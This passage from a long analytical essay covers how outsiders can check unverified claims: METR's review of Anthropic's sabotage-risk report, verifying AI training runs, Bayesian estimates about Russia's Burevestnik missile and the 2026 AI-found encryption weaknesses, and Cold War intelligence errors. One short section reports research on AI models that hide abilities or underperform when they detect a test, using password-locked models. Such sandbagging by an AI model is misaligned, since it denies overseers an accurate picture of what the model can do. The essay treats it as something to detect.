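A company can also show confidential material to a reviewer, who then publishes an opinion on it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done several such reviews. For one of them, in early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, according to METR (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers could learn whether the passages they could not see mattered.

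In October 2026 the hidden material did change the reviewer's assessment. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting on goals that nobody had meant to give them. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

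Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated how good the monitoring was. The episode also supports this kind of review, since Anthropic gave METR material that made Anthropic look worse and METR reported that it did, which gives METR's approval more weight.

A reviewer still depends on what the company hands over, and it matters who picks the reviewer. Anthropic hired six security firms to check the flaws that Claude found. According to Anthropic, the firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed as real and gave 88% of them exactly the same severity rating as Claude. But Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe security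 flaws, according to VulnCheck.

This is a good reason to get an opinion from someone the claimant did not choose or pay. It does not prove that the firms were biased, because they rated a different set of flaws, maintainers apply their own rules, and the curl reports came from a newer service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

Governments can also act as reviewers. In December 2026, they reviewed encryption weaknesses whose details Anthropic and OpenAI withheld from the public.

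### Inspecting the computers

Rival states are unlikely to accept each other's choice of reviewer, so researchers have looked for ways to check the computers themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that some of this technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart's paper on verification covers many of the same methods.

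| Method | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and interview staff | Yes, if the host agrees | They see only the sites they know about |
| Tests run on secure chips | Partly; suitable chips are on sale | The owner can tamper with the machine |
| Inspectors rerun samples of the training | For small models; probably years away for the largest | They need access to weights and data |
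| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Probably years away | A rival state would try to defeat them |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | For very small models; years away for large ones | Enormous computing cost |

Secure chips can hide the data they process, even from the machine's owner, and sign a statement of which program they ran. A tester could use them to put secret questions to a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. But the owner has physical access to the machine and plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025 American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from server processors and forge such statements. A business renting a computer might accept that risk, but a government checking on a rival probably should not.

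A developer can make training checkable by saving snapshots of the weights during training and publishing a hash of each snapshot and of the training data. Inspectors then choose stretches of the training at random, rerun them in a secure room, and see whether each snapshot leads to the next. If the developer has faked a tenth of 10,000 stretches and the inspectors rerun 30, the chance that they hit at least one fake is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, using 0.3% of the original computing. Chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors have to allow for small differences without leaving room to cheat.

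With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would not have to show anyone the weights. It is a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the secret numbers used in it. But producing one can take thousands of times as much computing as the calculation itself, so it is not feasible for a large training run.

These methods mostly verify how a developer trained a model and on how many chips. Someone still has to test the model to find out what it can do.

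### A stronger model, or a model that holds back

A successful test shows that a claimant has at least a certain ability, but it can't rule out that the claimant has something better. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, and outsiders know this because the company disclosed it in its risk report. To prove that it had no such model, a developer would have to account for how it had used all its chips and show that it had not rented or borrowed others.

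Poor results are even harder to interpret, because the staff may not have tried hard to get good ones, or the model may have performed worse because it detected the test. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied hidden abilities by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good answers was often enough to restore good performance without the password. Testers can use the same technique on a model they suspect of hiding an ability, but only if the developer lets them train it.

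A claim that an AI model can do something is easier to check than a claim that it can't. If a lab says its model can break into a network, outsiders can ask to watch it do so.

### What Russia could have offered in 2018

Russia could have released telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends back by radio during a test. Washington and Moscow had exchanged telemetry from ballistic-missile tests under their arms treaties, although those rules did not cover cruise missiles. A file handed over months later would have been weak evidence, because Russian engineers could have edited it or made it up. Publishing a hash of the file on the day of Putin's speech would have exposed any later edits, but the file could still have been false from the start. Live, unencrypted signals would have been more convincing, because foreign ships and aircraft could have recorded them and worked out where they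 came from. However, Western militaries would also have learned a lot about the engine from them.

Russia might have given away less by flying the missile where others could watch. It could have announced a date and a stretch of international water, and let foreign aircraft and radars track the flight. The missile could fly at most about 4,200 kilometres if it burned kerosene instead of using a reactor. A six-hour flight at the speed implied by Gerasimov's figures would cover about 5,600 kilometres, which would be strong evidence of a working reactor without anyone looking inside. Observers would still have learned how the missile appears on radar, and might have collected particles from its exhaust. Neighbouring countries would also have objected to a reactor circling over their fishing grounds.

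Observers at the launch site would have been less useful, because they could have confirmed the launch but the missile would soon have flown out of sight. Russia does sometimes accept such visitors. For example, it showed the Avangard to American inspectors in 2019.

As the disclosure model predicts, we can't conclude much from Russia's refusal to release engine data or hold a public flight, since either would have revealed a lot. But Russia could have published just the duration of a flight, which would have revealed very little. American intelligence had evidently tracked the tests, since its officials were leaking flight times to the second within three months of the speech. Russia's silence about the duration was therefore more suspicious, though only mildly, since armed forces keep many harmless facts secret out of habit. In October 2025 Gerasimov volunteered both the distance and the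 duration. Russian policy may have changed, but the simpler explanation is that in March 2018 Russia had no flight time worth announcing.

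## Turning the evidence into a probability

Air filters in Norway showed no unusual radioactivity after the October 2025 flight, which was slight evidence against a working reactor. Norwegian intelligence's report of a very long flight was evidence for one. An analyst still has to decide how far to believe Gerasimov, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence of different strengths.

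It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance means odds of 60/40, or 1.5. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

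A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.5 give 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence is.

### Did a reactor power the October 2025 flight?

Suppose an analyst starts at 60%. This number and the others in the example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The 60% already accounts for Gerasimov's claim, Russia's record, and Hecla and Kemp's finding that such a missile is feasible, so the analyst should not count any of these again later.

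The new evidence is that, as far as Iversen knew in August 2026, no monitoring station had detected anything. If a reactor did power the flight, the analyst might put the chance of this at 0.7, because the wind could easily have carried the particles away from the stations. If it did not, the chance is higher but still a little below 1, say 0.98, because material from some other reactor could have reached the filters and misled people. Then

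likelihood ratio = 0.7 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.71

new odds = 1.5 × 0.71 ≈ 1.07, or about 52%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 flights, each of which the analyst gives a 60% chance of being nuclear-powered. The reactor works in 600 of them, and the stations find nothing after 420 of those. The stations also find nothing after 392 of the other 400 flights. So they find nothing after 812 flights in total, and 420 of those, or 52%, were nuclear-powered.

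A detection would have changed the analyst's probability much more. Its ratio would have been 0.3 ÷ 0.02, or 15, which raises 60% to 96%. But the analyst would have given a detection only about a 19% chance. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, 96% and 52% average to the original 60%. The weighted average always equals the starting probability, because an analyst who expected the filters to lower the probability whatever they showed should have lowered it already.

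People will disagree most about the 0.7. Simonsen, the Norwegian radiation authority's spokesperson, stressed the distance when she spoke to The Barents Observer, but she also called the authority's routine monitoring "extremely sensitive". Someone who gives more weight to the sensitivity might put the stations' chance of detecting a working reactor at 70%, while someone who gives more weight to the distance might say 5%. The table shows how much this choice affects the result.

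| Starting probability | Stations had a 5% chance of detecting a working reactor | 30% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| 60% | 59% | 52% | 31% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 63% |

Unless the stations were likely to detect a working reactor, the starting probability affects the result far more than the filter readings do. Two analysts who start at 30% and 85% will still be far apart after taking the readings into account. But they can now see that they disagree about Russia's credibility or engineering, and that arguing about Norwegian air filters won't settle the disagreement.

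### Launch, reactor and distance

The second piece of evidence is the Norwegian Intelligence Service's statement that the missile flew several thousand kilometres. Say the chance of such a statement is 0.6 if the reactor drove the missile and 0.1 if it didn't. The second figure is above zero because Russia could have flown a version that used kerosene instead. The ratio of 6 raises the odds from 1.07 to 6.4 and the probability from 52% to 87%.

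This is slightly too generous. A reactor that ran for hours would release more material than one that ran for minutes, so anyone who accepts the long flight should think a detection was more likely and give the lack of one more weight. If the ratio drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the final figure is 82%. Multiplying ratios is safe only if each one is estimated given the evidence already counted.

The 87% is for the reactor alone. The launch and the distance need their own figures:

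| Claim about 21 October 2025 | Illustrative probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia launched a Burevestnik | 99% | Norway confirmed it, and the ships and aircraft fit |
| A reactor drove it | 87% | Norway's "several thousand kilometres" is hard to reach on kerosene |
| It flew 14,000 km | 61% | Gerasimov is the only source for the figure |

The last figure, 61%, is the 87% chance that the reactor worked multiplied by an assumed 70% chance that the missile covered the full distance if it did. The table ignores the chance that the missile covered the distance without a reactor because it is so small. A newspaper that reported an "87% chance that Russia's claim is true" would be right about only one of the three claims.

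### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the public had to judge an AI claim about encryption with even less to look at than Putin's twelve seconds of film. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much internet encryption relies on one of two families of mathematical problem, known as RSA and elliptic curves, that nobody is known to be able to solve fast enough to threaten it. Nobody has built a large quantum computer, but one could solve both. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and governments and companies are slowly moving to them.

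Rumours that AI had broken RSA had been circulating for two weeks when Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The papers concerned the new standards, not RSA. One described a way for a future quantum computer to attack the standards, and the other three supported their security. Cryptographers could read the papers, and by the next day they had concluded that there was no practical threat (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

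Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, issued a warning on a different subject. It told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had made discoveries that affect encryption now in use, and called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat' to encryption* (2026). On the same day the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. Neither document named an algorithm.

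The NSA signed both the joint statement and its own notice, and both can be true, although many readers thought the government was contradicting itself. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A weakness that takes years to exploit, or that only a rich state could use against a few targets, could still be significant. The NSA's notice was for people who must keep secrets for decades. Even a slow threat is already urgent for them, because a rival can record their messages today and read them whenever it finds a way.

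The NSA's practical advice also suggests that the threat is not imminent. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points to a "strange tension" between the memo's urgent tone and its six-step list, which begins with an inventory of the encryption an organisation uses. The NSA would probably recommend a faster first step if it expected an attack next week.

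On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses had always existed. According to the companies, the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's four papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

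### What the two companies claimed

The statement combines several claims, as Putin's speech did. The companies claim that encryption people use has a real weakness, that they both found it, and that nobody can yet use it against the public. They do not say whether they found the same weakness or two different ones.

The statement is less clear about how much of the work AI did. It credits "researchers" who were testing models, while headlines credited the models themselves, as in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). The headlines may well be right, since the same companies' models had been solving famous problems all autumn. But helping a mathematician and working alone are different AI capabilities, and the statement is consistent with either.

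Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weakness only undermines the mathematical assumptions behind the affected encryption or breaks the encryption completely. Cryptographers often call a system "broken" if any attack on it is faster than its designers intended, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe, whereas a bank customer would take the word to mean that money could be stolen.

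The most alarming report came on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA that they had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. He does not say how much would be enough. The threat is serious if an attack needs a month in a large data centre, but only theoretical if it needs every chip on Earth for a century.

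### Motives, feasibility and proof

Both companies stood to gain from seeming to have powerful models, but in this case they promoted themselves less than usual. The government spoke first, the Financial Times linked the discoveries to the two companies a day later, and the companies confirmed the link two days after that, in a statement playing down the danger. Publicity could also hurt them, because they want to continue their research on cryptography and every frightening headline makes it more likely that the government will stop them.

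This may already have happened. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Reuters reported on the same day that the NSA had already shut the research down and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Reuters confirmed a pause at all three labs. The pause is better evidence than the statement, because companies that had just argued in public against slowing such research would be unlikely to stop it over a result that did not hold up.

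The NSA has mixed motives. It already wanted organisations to change their encryption, and in June President Trump had signed an order to speed this up, so an alarming notice served its purposes. But the agency also eavesdrops on foreign governments, which gets harder if the rest of the world upgrades sooner. Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the labs did, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

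Feasibility gives little reason to doubt the claim, because RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, unlike the one-time pad, have not been proved secure. Anthropic's record on this subject was short but good. It had published a cryptographic result on 30 November with a fair description of its limits, and outsiders had agreed with it.

The early move to new standards is a costly signal, though a fairly weak one. Changing a large company's encryption in months is expensive and can cause outages. But the NSA was urging everyone to switch, both companies would have had to do so within a few years anyway, and so far they have only promised. Outsiders will be able to check part of the promise in 2027, because a browser can detect which kind of encryption a website uses.

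The companies could have offered more proof without helping an attacker. They could have published a hash commitment to their reports, as Anthropic did for software flaws in April, but the joint statement does not include one. If the weakness allowed them to break real keys, they could also have decrypted a test message from an independent cryptographer. They could not do this if the weakness only reduces the work an attack needs and leaves it impossible in practice, so the lack of a demonstration fits what they say about the danger.

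### When a second source adds nothing

Two companies, three American agencies and Britain have now vouched for the discovery or at least referred to it as real. The number of sources matters less than whether each one found out for itself.

Suppose that a claim starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and that a source which has examined the evidence would be five times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. One supporting report raises the odds to 1.25 and the probability to 56%. A second report with the same ratio raises them to 6.25 and 86%, provided that its author examined the evidence separately. A source that merely repeats the first report would do so whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 56%, however many such sources there are.

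We usually do not know whether one source is repeating another. Suppose a source that checks for itself supports a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 15% of the time, a ratio of 5. If there is a 50% chance that the second source just copied the first, its chance of agreeing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 when it is false.

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
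|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 86% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 100% | 1 | 56% |

A source with an even chance of being a copy provides much less than half as much evidence as an independent one, because a copier repeats false claims as readily as true ones.

### How many independent sources are there?

The two labs are competitors, and if each really found a weakness without knowing of the other's work, that is strong support for the claim, because two teams rarely make the same mistake in a long proof. However, only the companies say that they worked separately, and they withhold the exact dates that outsiders would need to judge whether one lab might have heard about the other's result first. Even a rumour that a problem has a solution makes it easier to find one, since people then know that the search is worth the computing power.

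The labs are a single source on how dangerous the discovery is. They published nearly the same text on their two websites, after consulting the government about "what to disclose and when". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government coordinated its own statements with theirs that day. The three agencies had also made their assessment of 2 December "in consultation with these technology companies". So when the companies and the government both say there is no immediate threat, their statements largely come from the same discussions.

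The NSA probably examined the mathematics. It employs many mathematicians, had apparently known about the labs' progress for months, and would have looked foolish if an error had led it to tell military network operators to hurry. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare". But the joint statement contains no description of any check, only a mention that the companies "disclosed discoveries".

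Britain's confirmation is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Britain may not have checked the discovery itself. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". "Valid" is a strong word for a technical official to use. Yet *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse also said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it were "for NSA". His reported remarks don't show whether British mathematicians checked the result or the NCSC trusted an ally that is usually right about such things. The prime minister's office said only that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to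 *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

Other apparent confirmations are even weaker evidence. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two labs in supporting the move to new standards, but they could do that without having seen the discovery. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have been discussing Anthropic's published papers, not the secret findings.

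Soghoian has collected well-known experts' guesses about which algorithm is affected, and several point towards elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, drew an inference from the NSA's guidance. Bruce Schneier relayed a claim from a "reliable source". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. None of these accounts is official, and all three may trace back to the NSA, so they may not be independent confirmations.

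According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 3 December that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA used in online finance. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Readers cannot tell whether these two worked at the labs or in government, or whether one had heard it from the other. The report also leaves open what the findings mean for other kinds of encryption.

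The price of Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, dropped sharply that week. Most traders had read the same announcements as everyone else, and a frightening announcement pushes the price down whether or not it is accurate. The drop was therefore weak evidence that traders knew something, though some people took it as a sign that they did. On the day of the labs' statement, Bitcoin rose briefly from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The labs had said nothing either way in the statement about the mathematics that Bitcoin uses.

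### What cryptographers doubt

The sceptics mostly doubt a bigger claim than the one the labs made. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, wrote that people were reading too much into the warnings, which he considered a strategic priority and not an emergency. A cryptographer can agree with all of this and still believe that the labs found a real weakness.

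Academic cryptographers have said little about the secret findings, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from their silence. Most of them have not seen the result. Soghoian understands that those who have seen it had to promise secrecy and would lose access if they talked, so they would be silent whether the result was brilliant or disappointing. Silence would normally be suspicious, because cryptographers enjoy finding flaws in each other's work and usually refute a false claim about encryption within a week.

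### Putting numbers on the discovery

The narrowest claim is that at least one lab found a real mathematical weakness in encryption now in use. If an analyst would have given this a 20% chance before the warnings, and each of the four main sources has a likelihood ratio of 5 when fully independent, the resulting probability depends almost entirely on how independent the sources are.

| Source | All independent | Partly independent | All repeat the first lab |
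|---|---|---|---|
| First lab | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second lab | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| NSA | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Britain's NCSC | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Probability, starting from 20% | 99% | 94% | 56% |

The middle column seems the most reasonable. It gives significant weight to a competitor's separate discovery and to an agency that could check the mathematics and had reason to, but little to an ally that got its information from that agency. With the same ratios, an analyst who started at 5% would end at 78%. The claim is therefore probably true, and a sceptic would have to believe either that the NSA issued its warning without checking or that its mathematicians missed an error.

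Whether someone can already use the weakness against ordinary people is a separate question. Officials would want to calm the public in either case, so the ratio for their reassurances should be fairly close to 1. Their actions are more informative. According to Martin, Britain has kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems. Suppose the chance of keeping that date is 0.9 if there is no immediate danger and 0.2 if there is, since a government might still keep it to avoid causing panic. The ratio for immediate danger is then 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, which lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 2%.

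The hardest question is whether the weakness will become usable within a few years. VandeHei's report suggests that the labs think it might, but it names no source, and the public has no other evidence about how much computing power an attack would take. Any probability between 10% and 60% would be defensible. Stating such a wide range is still useful because it shows that the official warnings have not settled the question.

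### The same calculation for March 2018

On the day of Putin's speech the public had no proof either, so anyone judging by proof alone would have given the two announcements the same probability.

An analyst in 2018 might have started with a 30% probability that a reactor had driven a missile in flight. Putin was about as likely to claim success whether or not it had, so his word had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and left the estimate almost unchanged. The American officials who told Fox News that the test had failed were not neutral, but they did not depend on Russia for their information. If their statement was five times as likely after a failure as after a success, the probability drops from 30% to 8%.

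The same method gives about 8% for the reactor in March 2018 and about 94% for the weakness in December 2026, although the public had seen no proof of either. The estimates differ because in 2018 the one source with separate information contradicted the claimant, while in 2026 a competitor said it had made a similar discovery and an agency able to find a mistake acted as if there was none.

However, the evidence was better in 2018 in one respect, because the American officials had no reason to protect Putin. They would have been glad to expose a false claim, and they did. The main supporters of the encryption claim are two American companies, their own government and a close ally, who agreed among themselves on much of what the public would hear. An assessment by an academic cryptographer who had read the full result, had no tie to any of them and was free to call it wrong would add more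 evidence than the support of another allied government.

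## Deciding what to do while the claim remains unverified

An analyst who gives Putin's 2018 claim a probability of 8% still has to decide whether to do anything about it. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, because insurance costs little compared with a fire. Similarly, a government can think a rival's claim is probably false and still be right to prepare in case it is true.

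### When a precaution is worth its price

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the claim is true. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the precaution saves *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, the threshold for taking it is 5%, so a claim with an 8% probability of being true justifies the precaution. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10% and the same claim no longer justifies it. The relevant loss is the part the precaution would prevent, not all the damage the weapon could do. Even a claim that is certainly true may call for no response if nothing useful can be done, or if the rival could already do the same damage by other means.

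This rule leaves out how other people react. A visible response may lead the rival to build more weapons, a cost *R* that arises whether or not the claim was true. It may also give a bluffer what it wanted and encourage more bluffs, a cost *B* that arises only if the claim was false. With both included, the response is worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *R* + *B*) ÷ (*L* + *B*)

| Response, with *C* = 1 and *L* = 20 | *R* | *B* | Threshold |
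|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Visible, and the rival reacts | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Visible, the rival reacts, and bluffing pays | 3 | 4 | 33% |

These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But the example shows why a government might quietly improve its radar in response to a claim it thinks is probably false, yet need much better evidence before announcing a new missile.

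### Believing too much: the missile gap

The best-documented case of overreaction to a weapons claim began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev then claimed much more. In February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

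Their own intelligence estimates had alarmed the Americans before Khrushchev made that announcement. In November 1957 US intelligence estimated that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, traces this number to an earlier, mistaken prediction that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers. When those bombers never appeared, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

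By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Six tests were inconsistent with the forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles. Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but it was the forecast that was wrong. In June 1959 a CIA paper still treated Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact.

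The next major estimate came out in early 1960. Its conclusions, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, predicted 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force expected 880 by mid-1964. Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy dissented with a figure of 50 for mid-1961, but their figure in the declassified conclusions is about 140. Even these sceptics were far too high at first, though they seem to have come down to 50 in the following estimate, later in 1960.

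Better evidence came in August 1960, when the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy flights. A single photograph could prove that a missile base existed, but the Americans could rule out others only by photographing everywhere they might be. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the CIA and most of the other agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

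| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 | End of 1962 |
| Early 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Already in place |

### Were there "exactly four" Soviet missiles?

Many accounts say that the September 1961 estimate counted four Soviet ICBMs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner, as writing that the estimate found "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, compared with about forty American ones.

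That number does not appear in the declassified text, which the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces with some passages still censored. The text gives a range of 10 to 25. At the low end, the analysts accepted that the Soviets might be able to fire only a "token" salvo from "a few launchers", at the Tyuratam test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. The Air Force disagreed and put the number at about 50.

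Four is still close to the truth. The Soviet Union built four launch sites at Plesetsk for its first ICBM, the R-7A, according to NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*. RussianSpaceWeb adds two pads at Tyuratam, where crews needed 12 to 16 hours to prepare a launch. Ellsberg's figure is therefore a fair count of what the Soviet Union had at Plesetsk, but a poor guide to what American intelligence believed. The United States had forty missiles, so it would have thought it led by between 1.6 and 4 to one, not ten to one.

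### What the United States had built by then

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and did not wait for satellite evidence of whether it existed. Within days of taking office in January 1961, he ordered faster work on the Polaris missile submarines and on "our entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). In March he asked Congress for ten more submarines, which would bring the total to 29, and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM based in underground silos.

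Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, justified the Minuteman request with an "insurance philosophy". He said the extra factory capacity "may never need to be used" but would save time if the threat grew. This was a sensible response to an uncertain estimate, because the government could leave the capacity idle if the threat turned out to be small. The submarines were also a reasonable precaution, because a Soviet first strike could not easily destroy them. They made the country safer whether the Soviets had 20 missiles or 200.

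However, the programme grew beyond insurance. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). McNamara, who was defence secretary throughout the build-up, said in the speech that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had accurate information about Soviet plans.

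The missile gap was only one cause of the build-up. Washington had begun some of the programmes earlier, and the armed services wanted the weapons anyway. The September 1961 estimate also predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so the threat had shrunk but not gone away. Khrushchev ultimately gained little from the bluff. He had wanted the Americans to treat him as an equal, but they built a force he could not match.

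### Believing too little: the Soviet atomic bomb

American intelligence had made the opposite mistake a decade before. On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that analysts repeated the 1953 date in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

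The CIA's forecast had become more precise over time but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They later settled on 1953, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that this belief rested on prewar geological surveys, and that by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

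The CIA had evidence that should have made it less confident. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. Analysts calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But they decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore, and trusted the old surveys over the evidence from the shipments.

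This feasibility test used an incorrect number. It resembles Luzin's argument that a reactor could not fit in a cruise missile, but the people who made this mistake were advising a president.

In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had also said publicly that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. Many Americans dismissed this as a bluff. They were right that Moscow had no bomb then, but it had one less than two years later. Putin's claim about the Burevestnik's reactor seems to have followed a similar course over a longer period.

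The US Air Force took a precaution that worked well: it flew aircraft with air filters to look for radioactive debris, although the official forecast implied that there would be nothing to find for years. In early September 1949, one of these aircraft, flying near the coast of Asia, picked up debris from the Soviet test. The flights cost little compared with the harm of not knowing, so even a small chance of an early Soviet bomb justified them.

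### How Washington and NATO responded to the Burevestnik

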